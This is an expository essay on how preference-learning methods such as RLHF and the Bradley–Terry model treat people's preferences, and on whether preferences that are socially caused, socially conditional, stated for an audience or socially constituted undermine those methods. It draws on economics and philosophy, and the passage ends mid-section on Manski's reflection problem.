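# Preference learning when preferences are social rather than individual

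## How preference learning models a person

Preference learning is a family of methods that use people's choices, ratings or comparisons to infer what they want. AI developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but the developers cannot write down a rule for it. For example, someone might judge which of two summaries reads better. Preference learning became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained partly on people's judgments of its answers.

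The usual methods treat each answer as a noisy report of how much a person likes something, where that liking is private and stays the same from one question to the next. Economists and sociologists have long described preferences that do not fit this model. People want a bigger house because the neighbours have one, or praise a book because colleagues are listening, and a juror may vote for a verdict they would never choose as a friend of the accused. A system that learns from these people's answers learns partly about their neighbours, audiences and roles. How much trouble this causes depends on the exact assumptions behind the usual methods.

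### Preferences, utility and choice

In economics and decision theory, a preference is a ranking of options. Utility is a number attached to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. It need not measure pleasure or any other mental state. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's rankings of gambles obey certain consistency rules, some utility function represents those rankings, and the person's choices maximise its expected value. One rule, transitivity, requires that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes theorems of this kind as the support for a very common step in machine learning, in which people's choices are used to infer a single quantity that a computer can maximise.

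A stated preference is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices are taken to show they want. A diner who says they would like the salad and then orders the chips has stated a preference for salad and revealed one for chips. The comparisons used to train chatbots are closer to stated preferences, even though they involve choosing between two replies, because the person choosing does not bear the consequences of either reply.

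### Training a language model on comparisons

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that it could work with large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the clip that better matched a short description of the task. Each choice typically took three to five seconds. About an hour of these choices was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify with a formula.

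Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same idea to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as raters, the people who compare or score AI outputs to produce training data. The raters first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The raters then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt, which gave six pairwise comparisons for four replies and 36 for nine. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, higher for replies that raters would tend to prefer. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise that number, with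 a penalty for moving too far from the version trained by imitation. The reward model replaced all the raters in this step, so the language model was trained toward whatever the reward model had learned from their answers.

The raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested each model on the group left out. The models predicted the preferences of the left-out raters with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for raters in the training data. The drop is small, but all the raters had passed the same screening test, read the same instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers described what they had captured as "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves.

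Direct preference optimization, a relative of RLHF, trains the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rawat (2026) shows in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the method's derivation relies on the same formula as RLHF for how people choose. Inverse reinforcement learning, another relative, infers a reward from people's demonstrations, whereas RLHF infers it from comparisons they are asked to make.

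RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the form of a useful answer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which applies where a program can check the result, as in mathematics. He associates preference training largely with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If he is right, preference learning is used mostly where there is no answer key, which is also where a rater's surroundings can most influence their judgment.

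### From comparisons to scores

To get from "this reply beat that one" to a number for each reply, researchers need a formula that links scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. A two-point gap gives 88%, and a three-point gap gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

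The predicted choices depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding five points to the score of every reply to a prompt changes none of them. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and comparisons alone give no reason to think that a reply scoring 3 on one prompt is as good as a reply scoring 3 on another. The formula can be tested by checking whether the gaps add up. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is one point, so A scores two points more than C, and the formula predicts that raters will choose A over C 88% of the time.

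Boltzmann rationality applies the same idea to actions of any kind, such as taking a route to work or buying a car. The name comes from a distribution in physics. For a choice c with expected utility E[U(c)], the model sets

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta E[U(c)]}$$

so that better actions are exponentially more likely. The parameter β (beta) stands for how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. A person with weak preferences who chooses carefully and a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can produce identical data, because doubling every utility and halving β changes nothing.

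In both models, people make mistakes mainly when the options are close. Christiano and colleagues thought this was too generous, because a tired or distracted person can press the wrong button even when one option is much better. They added an assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time, but this still treats errors as a matter of chance.

### What the formula takes for granted

A developer who fits one Bradley–Terry reward model to a pile of comparisons, and reads its scores as what a person wants, has in effect assumed four things about that person:

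1. Each output has one score for a given prompt. Any conflict between, say, honesty and kindness has already been settled and folded into a single number.
2. The score is the same in every setting, whether the person is at work or at home, in a hurry or at leisure.
3. The score does not depend on other people: on what they have, what they chose or what they expect.
4. Errors are chance. They become rarer as the gap in scores grows, and they have nothing to do with who is asking or who is watching.

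Textbooks give overlapping lists of the assumptions behind preference learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions that preferences are transitive, that a single scalar reward represents them, that they depend only on differences in score, and that comparisons are independent of each other and unaffected by who the rater is. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. A person may violate transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains by different attributes dominating different comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and warns that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that alignment with human rewards treats preferences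 as "static, complete, acontextual, and asocial", and they would replace preferences as the target altogether.

The mathematics requires much less than this. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations of the formula, many of which involve no psychology. Ernst Zermelo first published it in 1928 to rate the strength of chess players, which is not a preference. One derivation assumes only that the odds of A beating B, multiplied by the odds of B beating C, equal the odds of A beating C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the formula holds for training data if and only if each output for a given prompt can be assigned a single positive number, so that the odds between any two compared outputs are the ratio of their numbers.

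That condition requires one score per output, but it doesn't require the score to belong to one person, stay the same across settings or be unaffected by other people. The reward function takes a prompt as input, and a developer can add the rater's identity, the instructions or the audience to that input and fit a different score for each. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does part of this by keeping the Bradley–Terry formula but giving each type of person a separate reward function. So the last three assumptions on the list come from practice, specifically from what developers leave out of the data. Hidden context is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's data.

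Suppose a rater working alone chooses a blunt reply over a tactful one 73% of the time, but only 27% of the time when a supervisor will read the answers. If half the data come from each situation and nobody recorded which, the blunt reply wins 50% of the comparisons and the fitted reward gap is zero. The reward model then represents the rater as indifferent, although the rater was not indifferent in either situation. The model still fits the data perfectly, because with a single pair of replies, some reward gap matches any percentage strictly between 0 and 100. A good fit therefore does not show that the model's assumptions about the person hold.

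With three replies, the mixture can show up in the data, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose A leads B by two points and B ties with C when the rater is alone, but A ties with B and B leads C by two points when the supervisor is reading. If half the data come from each setting, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. The formula then predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 88%. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the data don't fit the formula, as here, fitting still returns the set of Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons somebody chose to collect.

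Defenders of the method can reply that nobody takes the formula literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises reading it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) goes further, arguing that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly, so exact probabilities matter little and Bradley–Terry is one option among several. This is a fair answer to the 83% and the 88%, but it does not help with the blunt and tactful replies, where the supervisor's presence reverses the order and no single ranking is right for both situations.

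The presumption that other people can be left out of a model of someone's preferences predates RLHF. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) distinguish the explicit assumptions that RLHF inherited from economics and control theory from the presumptions that came with them as habits of practice. Citing Albert Hirschman, they describe a minority of economists who hold that people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's, so individual preferences are always part of larger social relations. They observe that RLHF does not reflect this view.

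### How researchers treat preferences and values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues tried to measure how common these habits are. They started from four heavily cited papers, including those by Christiano and Ouyang and their colleagues, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the co-authors read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as fixed or changing.

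Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 82% use preferences in place of values. Only 9% base values on principles. About 87% use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and 91% do not specify which group of people's values they mean.

How the sample was chosen explains some of this. All four starting papers are landmarks of preference learning, so the papers that cite them were likely to discuss preferences. Smart and colleagues themselves remark that utility maximisation is built into RLHF. The figures describe influential work in one tradition up to 2024 better than they describe the whole field.

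The coding is also less reliable on some questions than on others. The review reports average agreement between readers of around 85%, but the fifteen figures in its table average about 70%. Readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles, and 75% of the time on whether it defines values at all. The question most relevant to whether the field ignores social life is whether a paper treats values as individual or collective. The review reports that most papers treat them as individual, but readers agreed on this question only 61% of the time, which is barely better than chance given how often each answer came up.

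## What it means for a preference to be social

Readers struggle to agree on whether a paper treats values as individual or collective, perhaps partly because the question covers several claims. Calling a preference social could mean that other people helped to produce it, that it depends on what other people are doing, that the person states it for an audience, or that it can't be described without mentioning other people. A preference can be social in one of these senses but not another, and each sense creates different problems for a system that learns from people's choices.

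### Four tests

Each claim can be tested by imagining the person without certain other people and seeing what changes. The tests differ in which people are removed and at what point in the person's life.

| Claim about the preference | What to imagine | The claim holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Socially caused | Certain people never influenced this person | The person would not have come to have the preference |
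| Socially conditional | Other people are absent, or do, have or expect something different, and the choice is secret either way | The person would choose differently |
| Stated for an audience | Everything stays the same, except that nobody will find out what the person answered | The answer would change |
| Socially constituted | The relationship, group, role or shared practice does not exist | There would be nothing left to want |

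Researchers can run some of these tests as experiments. They can easily hide a rater's answers from a supervisor, but changing what someone's neighbours own is harder. They can't rerun a person's upbringing, so claims about where a preference came from usually rest on comparisons between people who were raised differently. No experiment can settle whether a preference is socially constituted, because that is a question about meaning. For example, if every court closed permanently, some people might still want to be judges, but nothing that happened to them could count as fulfilling that wish.

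A socially caused preference need not cause problems for a reward model, since the Bradley–Terry formula makes no assumption about how the person acquired it. With a socially conditional preference, the score changes when other people's circumstances change, so a model trained in one setting can be wrong in another. If raters answer for an audience, the model learns what they choose when others are watching. A socially constituted preference may be hard to learn because the learner's descriptions of the options may not contain enough information to state what the person wants.

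### Four cases

Suppose a man loves very spicy food because his family cooked it. He would probably not have the taste without them, so it is socially caused. He orders the hottest curry when he eats alone and would report the same taste in an anonymous survey, so it is neither socially conditional nor stated for an audience. He can also describe what he wants, a burning sensation and certain flavours, without mentioning his family. A system that learned that he likes chillies would still be right after he moved abroad. If he wanted to eat his mother's dishes with his brothers at New Year, however, his family would be part of what he wanted, and a restaurant that copied the recipes exactly could not provide it.

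In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest choosing from a fruit basket. She takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, because taking the last one would be impolite, but takes an apple when it holds two. Her choices make sense, yet they break a standard rule of rational choice theory, that an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

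The guest is also a problem for the Boltzmann model of choice. Suppose that with one apple in the basket she takes nothing 90% of the time, so the odds are nine to one against the apple. The model gives each option a fixed score, so those odds stay the same whatever else is on offer. A second, identical apple gets the same score as the first, which makes the odds for nothing, the first apple and the second apple nine to one to one. The model therefore predicts that she will take nothing 82% of the time, but with two apples in the basket she nearly always takes one.

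Critics of Sen reply that he has described the options in too little detail. Taking the last apple and taking one of two are different acts, and once they are labelled separately, the guest consistently prefers taking one of two apples to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last apple. This repair works, but whoever labels the options has to know enough about manners to see that the number of apples matters and the colour of the basket does not. If every difference in the setting produced a new option, no two choices could conflict, so the consistency rule would exclude nothing.

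Suppose a guest leaves an apple on the table. Her preference is socially caused, because somebody taught her manners. Her reason for leaving the apple would be clearer if the lights failed and nobody would know who took it. If she took it then, she had been choosing for an audience. If she left it for the others but would eat it once they had gone home, her preference is socially conditional. She might also leave it because she wants to behave decently, a wish she could not describe without the shared practice of manners. With the lights on, she leaves the apple in every case, so a record of those choices would not show which explanation is right.

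Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of social influence on preferences. The influence is instrumental when, for example, someone follows a norm because it is convenient. It is constitutive when a parent cares about a child, or when a feminist wants to uphold a norm of equality. The parent fits the definition of social constitution less neatly than this suggests. A parent may want only that this child is healthy and happy, and a kind neighbour could want the same thing. If someone else would bring the child up equally well, that parent would have everything they wanted, so their preference is about another person's welfare. But many parents would feel that they had lost something, because they also want to raise the child themselves, and nobody can state that wish without mentioning the relationship.

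The feminist is a clearer example because norms are shared. Her case also shows that a preference can be socially constituted without being socially conditional, since she may hold to equality most firmly where nobody around her practises it.

The wish to be a respected judge is social in two ways. Being a judge requires courts and laws, and the respect has to come from people who can tell a good ruling from a bad one. Someone alone on an island could put on a robe and write judgments, but they would not get what they wanted. The wish is partly about other people's opinions, but that does not mean the person states it to please them. A young lawyer may keep the ambition secret for years and admit to it only on an anonymous form.

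### Irreducibly social goods

The philosopher Charles Taylor defended a strong version of social constitution in a 1990 essay on what he called irreducibly social goods. *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* (Keba, 2010) explains these goods by contrasting them with ordinary public goods, such as clean air and national defence, which nobody can supply to one citizen and withhold from the next. Anyone can still work out why clean air is valuable by looking at what each person gets from it separately. Taylor calls such goods decomposable, and he argues that culture and language are not. A sentence has a meaning only because a language already exists. Since every sentence people have spoken depended on the language in this way, the language is more than the sum of those sentences.

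Taylor insists that this dependence is not causal. Neolithic villages had too few workers to build pyramids, but one can imagine a way round that. In his view there is no imaginable way round the need for shared meanings, because a thought needs them in order to be the thought that it is. Without any practice of judging cases, for instance, someone might feel angry at what had happened to them but could not think the verdict unjust. This distinction helps to separate the social causes of a preference from its social constitution. The people in a preference's history are causes of it if a different history could have produced the same preference, while a practice is part of its content if no history without that practice could have produced it.

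Taylor also rejects the idea that a culture is merely a means to satisfactions that people could in principle get some other way. Rothfork, in study notes on Taylor's *Philosophical Arguments* (1995), explains the point with the examples of physics, music and sport. People learn what these activities offer only by practising them for years, and in doing so they come to understand the activity and themselves differently. A beginner therefore cannot specify the benefit in advance and then compare ways of obtaining it.

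The political theorist Chandran Kukathas objects that something is valuable only if it is valuable to someone. He argues that groups have no interests apart from those of their members, so all group goods are ultimately goods for individuals. Keba replies that this objection doesn't apply to Taylor, who agrees that goods are always good for individuals. Taylor claims that some goods are good for people together, and that nobody can understand the value of such a good to each person by studying that person alone. Friendship is one example, since a person can't enjoy it alone the way they can enjoy clean air.

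Taylor values culture because people could not act or choose without it. Keba himself objects that it is arbitrary to give culture a special value on this ground, because culture depends on facts that are just as necessary. Every culture has some view of death, for example, and all those views have to accommodate the biological fact that people die. This objection counts against Taylor's political conclusions, such as his case for the autonomy of Quebec, but much less against the narrower claim about what preferences contain. Courts may exist because of human needs that are older than any culture, but a person who wants to be a judge still wants something that involves courts.

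### The argument that individual preference learning must fail

If some preferences are socially constituted, methods that model one person at a time seem to be in trouble. The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Individual preference learning gives each person a score for every option, and it describes the options without mentioning the person's relationships, groups, roles or shared practices.
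2. Some of the things people want are socially constituted, so nobody can say what they are without mentioning those relationships, groups, roles or practices.
3. If two options differ only in something that the descriptions leave out, the learner has to give them the same score.
4. Therefore the learner will give the same score to some options that the person ranks differently.
5. Therefore a system trained to raise those scores will sometimes fail to give people what they want, however much data it has.

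Suppose a father wants to read his daughter a bedtime story. If the learner records only which story the girl heard, how well it was read and when she fell asleep, it may score an audiobook as highly as the father, and more data of the same kind would not correct this.

The third premise is hard to dispute, because a function cannot return two values for one input. The examples of the judge and the father support the second premise. The first premise is the weak point, because "individual" can mean two things. A model can be individual because its scores belong to one person, or because its inputs leave out everyone else. The argument works only if the model is individual in the second sense, but the formulas don't require developers to build a model that is individual in either sense.

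In practice, the first premise is much more accurate for some systems than for others. It is fairly accurate for the simulated robot that learned to do a backflip, because the reward depended on how the robot moved. It is less accurate for a chatbot. A request for help with a wedding speech contains words like "sister" and "bride", so a reward model that scores the replies draws on the kind of shared language that Taylor had in mind. The reward model usually lacks information about the rater's or user's own relationships, beyond what they type. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to treat a person's preferences as independent of other people when the interaction is brief and separable from the rest of that person's social life. They are concerned about assistants that work for a person over a long period.

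### The individualist reply

Economists have a general answer to arguments of this kind, which is to put the other people into the individual's utility function. Gary Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, worked this out in detail. In his model, people want a small number of basic things, such as distinction in their occupation, and they produce these from goods, time and the characteristics of other people. For distinction, the relevant characteristics could be the opinions that others in the same occupation hold of them. If R is the amount of respect a judge enjoys, then

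$$R = D + h$$

where D is the respect that comes from her social environment without any effort on her part, and h is what she adds by working at it. If her money income is I, a unit of ordinary goods x costs p<sub>x</sub> and a unit of respect costs p<sub>R</sub>, her budget is

$$p_x x + p_R R = I + p_R D$$

Becker calls the right-hand side her social income. It consists of her money plus the value to her of her social surroundings.

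Suppose the judge's money income is 100, each unit of goods or respect costs 1, and her position brings her 20 free units of respect, so her social income is 120. If she always divides it equally between goods and respect, she has 60 units of each and has paid for 40 of the units of respect. Then a scandal ruins her court's reputation and the free respect disappears. Her social income falls to 100, so she has 50 units of each and now spends 50 on respect, perhaps by working longer hours for less pay. She has lost only 10 units of respect, although her surroundings supply 20 fewer. Becker shows that people partly offset changes in their social environment as long as they spend more on their own goods when their social income rises.

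Becker models families by letting one person's utility depend on what another consumes. Suppose a mother earns 80, her grown-up daughter earns 20, and the mother gives her 30 because she wants them both to have 50. If the daughter's pay rises by 10 and the mother's falls by 10, the mother gives 20 instead and they both still have 50. Becker's model predicts that shifting income between them makes no difference to what either consumes, provided that the mother keeps giving and transfers cost nothing. This prediction would fail, for example, if the mother cared about how much of the support came from her. An economist could allow for this by adding the gift itself to her utility function.

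Becker and his Chicago colleague George Stigler went further. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are stable over time and much the same for everyone. They look to changes in prices, income or skill to explain what others see as changes in taste. On their account, someone who hears a lot of good music comes to want more of it because practice has made them better at getting enjoyment from an hour of listening, while their underlying taste for musical enjoyment has stayed the same. The man who grew up with chillies would be a similar case, since his family gave him a skill.

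Stigler and Becker use the same equation for respect to explain fashion, with R now standing for social distinction. When some people gain distinction by wearing the new style, they lower the social environment of everyone else, which gives the others a reason to follow. Clothes can therefore change every year while the desire for distinction stays the same. Becker and Murphy later extended the approach in *Social Economics*, where utility depends on the social environment as well as on ordinary goods, and people's interactions help determine that environment.

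Preference learning need not fail when preferences are social. If a person ranks options consistently in each social situation, a function of the option and the situation can always reproduce all the rankings. For Sen's guest, the function scores taking an apple higher when another remains than when it is the last one. The judge's function can include her colleagues' opinions, and the father's can include who read the story. Each function still describes one person, although explaining its inputs requires talking about manners, courts or fatherhood. An individualist can therefore accept that the content of a preference is social and still model each person separately.

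### What the reply leaves open

A function that reproduces someone's past choices may not predict their next ones. Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they call it trivial in one sense because it only recommends applying standard economic logic as widely as possible. They defend it because it produces useful predictions, which come from changes in prices and incomes. Raters who compare two chatbot replies face no prices and have no budget to spend, so a developer who borrows the idea of a stable utility function with social inputs loses most of what made the idea testable in economics.

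The evidence on stability is also thin. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), an experiment named after Stigler and Becker's paper, randomly changed the opportunities open to participants and tracked their attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. Participants differed considerably at any one time. This counts against the idea that tastes are much the same in everyone, but Stigler and Becker could attribute the differences to past experience and accumulated skills. Taylor's musicians raise a harder question, because someone who spends ten years in an orchestra may come to care about things they could not have described at the start. Whether we call this a new preference or a new skill serving an old one, a learner that has only the beginner's choices cannot predict the experienced musician's.

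Even if the function is stable, the data may not reveal it. Becker notes that a person's social environment is not easy to observe, and he suggests inferring whether it helps or harms them from how their spending responds to income. Preference datasets contain no comparable data. Economists have proved that in some settings no amount of data on people's choices can distinguish social influence from other explanations.

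A small example shows how this can happen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss recursive utility functions, in which one person's utility depends on another's, as a partial way of representing social preferences. Suppose a mother and daughter each count the other's utility at half the weight of their own consumption:

$$U_m = c_m + 0.5\,U_d \qquad U_d = c_d + 0.5\,U_m$$

Here c is what each of them consumes. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

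$$U_m = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(c_m + 0.5\,c_d)$$

Multiplying a utility function by 4/3 does not change its rankings. The mother therefore makes the same choices about money as a woman who gives half weight to her daughter's consumption and takes no interest in her daughter's feelings about anyone else. But if the daughter had a baby, the mother with recursive utility would care more about the baby because her daughter did, while the other woman would not. A model fitted to their earlier choices about money could not predict which of them would help with the baby.

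The individualist reply also leaves open which preferences deserve to count. Becker's equations cover envy as well as love. If someone dislikes a neighbour's success, the neighbour's income enters the utility function with a negative sign instead of a positive one, and Becker notes that the person might then spend resources to lower that income, through malicious talk or even violence. An AI system that maximised this function would help with spite as well as generosity.

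A related problem concerns the people who appear in someone else's function. In the example above, the mother values her daughter's consumption half as much as her own. That weight reflects how much the mother cares, and the daughter's claim to a decent life does not shrink if her mother cares less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that recursive models do not solve the problem, because they still treat preferences as basic and give no way to judge whether an influence on them was good, when some social influences are oppressive. This is a fair criticism of using the function as a goal, but it matters much less to someone who uses the function only to predict what people will choose.

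### The oversocialised view of people

Even if preferences are social, it would be a mistake to model the group instead of the individual. The man from the chilli-eating family may have a sister who grew up eating the same food and hates it. Dennis Wrong criticised sociologists for a similar mistake in his 1961 paper *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology*. He argued that Talcott Parsons and others portrayed people as absorbing their society's norms and seeking approval, with nothing in them that resists. Wrong preferred Freud's view that people are social but never completely socialised.

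Mark Granovetter, in *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985), extended the criticism to economics. He calls the usual economic model undersocialised because it treats people as if they decide alone, and he thinks reformers who tried to bring society back in had often produced an oversocialised model instead. He observes that the two models are surprisingly alike, since both neglect people's actual relationships. The oversocialised model assumes that people have internalised their group's norms, so once a researcher knows the group, each person's particular friends, rivals and colleagues no longer matter.

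Becker's notion of social income helps describe the cases between these extremes. The judge got 20 of her 120 units, or a sixth, from her surroundings. As that share rises, other people's attitudes matter more to her welfare and her own income matters less. Becker thinks that writers who stress the social environment see little room for individual choice because they assume the share is very large. In his model, the share varies from person to person and has to be estimated from evidence.

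Replacing each rater with a demographic average would be the oversocialised mistake in preference learning. Two raters of the same age, religion and country may still disagree about a chatbot's medical advice because one has a sister who is a nurse. A dataset that recorded only their demographic groups would not distinguish between them.

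## Preferences that depend on what others have and choose

A neighbour's new extension can make a family dissatisfied with a house that suited them the day before, and a queue outside a restaurant can make a passer-by want to eat there. Both preferences are socially conditional. Economists have described such preferences for more than a century but have had much less success measuring them. To measure social influence, researchers must separate it from everything else that group members have in common, and ordinary records of people's choices often lack the information needed to do this.

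### Relative standing

Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people buy expensive things partly to display their wealth. A hand-made silver spoon is no better for eating soup than a cheap machine-made one, but it shows others that its owner can afford it. James Duesenberry, in *Income, Saving and the Theory of Consumer Behavior* (1949), described families who spend more because they keep seeing goods better than their own and become dissatisfied, whether or not anyone is watching them.

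Duesenberry used this idea to explain why rich American families saved a larger share of their income than poor ones in any one year, yet the country as a whole had not saved a larger share as it grew richer. If a family's saving depends on its position relative to other families, growth that raises everyone's income together should leave the saving rate unchanged. In 1957, Milton Friedman offered a rival explanation, that people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. Many of the high earners in any year are having an unusually good one, and they save the windfall. Lasting growth produces no windfall, so it doesn't raise the saving rate.

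Friedman could therefore explain the same figures without assuming that people respond to what their neighbours have. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), the economist Charles Manski cites Friedman's criticism of Duesenberry as typical of economists who explain apparent social effects entirely in terms of individuals. Sociologists tend to regard the same effects as fundamental. Manski thinks the two groups have not reached agreement because the available data on behaviour cannot readily distinguish between their hypotheses.

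A positional good is one whose value depends heavily on how it compares with what others have. Fred Hirsch introduced the term in 1976, and the economist Robert Frank developed it. A suit for a job interview is an example, because it helps most if it looks better than the other candidates' suits. If every candidate spends twice as much, their suits compare as before and each candidate has less money. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues that this kind of spending often imposes "large and tangible economic costs" on people who can't easily avoid them, beyond any envy it causes. For instance, parents who bid for houses near a good school raise the price for other parents without creating any more places. Frank (2005) suggests that people evolved to care about position because even in severe famines there was some food, and those who had more than others got it.

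In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to measure how common such concerns are by surveying 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and others would earn $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to earn more than others. Respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about it in holiday time. Grolleau and Saïd repeated the survey in France in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (2008), with mostly consistent results.

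These are only stated preferences, and the question mixes several motives. Choosing the first world makes everyone else $175,000 poorer, so a kind respondent might choose the second despite hating to be behind. Another respondent might doubt that money buys the same amount in both worlds, and choose the first to afford a house near a good school. The survey is good evidence that many people care about standing, but weaker evidence about how much they care.

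### Putting other people's income into the function

An individualist could write the utility of someone who cares about standing as

$$U = \text{own income} - s \times \text{others' average income}$$

where s is the weight the person gives to what others have. With incomes in thousands of dollars, the first world in the survey is worth 50 − 25s and the second is worth 100 − 200s. The first is better if 175s is more than 50, which means that s has to be above about 0.29. On this function, about half of the respondents had a weight above that figure. If utility depends on the logarithms of the two incomes instead, the dividing line is one third. The survey can't show which function is right, because one choice per person only places that person on one side of a line.

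To estimate s, a learner has to see choices in which other people's incomes differ between the options. Suppose a rater compares two outcomes, A and B, that affect only their own income. Under the Bradley–Terry model the choice depends on the gap in utility, which is

$$(\text{own}_A - s \times \text{others}) - (\text{own}_B - s \times \text{others}) = \text{own}_A - \text{own}_B$$

The weight s has disappeared, so such comparisons contain no information about it, however many are collected. A reward model fitted to them would still predict the rater's choices perfectly well. It would go wrong only if somebody used it to judge a change that affected everyone.

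The learner also has to know the person's reference group, the people they compare themselves with. Solnick and Hemenway avoided this difficulty by inventing the other people's incomes. Outside a survey, a nurse might compare her pay with that of other nurses, her brother or her neighbours, and each comparison gives a different figure for others' average income.

### Influence through other people's choices

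People also respond to what others choose, even when nobody's standing is at stake. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied this with a website called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

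They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, participants in the social worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight social worlds than among the participants who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between social worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second version.

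The songs that did best among independent participants rarely did badly in the social worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, in the *New York Times* in 2007. It came 26th out of 48 among independent participants, first in one social world and 40th in another.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking so that new arrivals saw the least downloaded songs listed as the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

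These results don't show that anyone's taste in music changed. In the second version of Music Lab, popular songs were at the top of the page, so participants may have reached them first. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme et al., 2012) reanalysed the data and found that the download counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A learner that treated downloads as revealed preferences would still have inferred eight different rankings from eight interchangeable groups of people.

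Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, separates three ways one person's choice can affect another's. The passer-by who sees the restaurant queue may conclude that the food is good, which changes their expectations. They may enjoy eating where other people eat, so the queue affects their preferences. Or they may find that there are no free tables, which limits what they can do. A reliable bad review would weaken the influence on expectations but would not affect someone who just likes a crowd. If Krumme and colleagues are right, the influence in Music Lab was mostly of the first kind, because participants used the counts to decide which songs were worth their time.

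### The reflection problem

Suppose a developer wants to know how formal the emails from an AI writing assistant should be. Office workers have their own ideas about this, but many also adjust to their colleagues. A simple utility function for such a person is

$$U(y) = -(1-b)(y-m)^2 - b(y-\bar{y})^2$$

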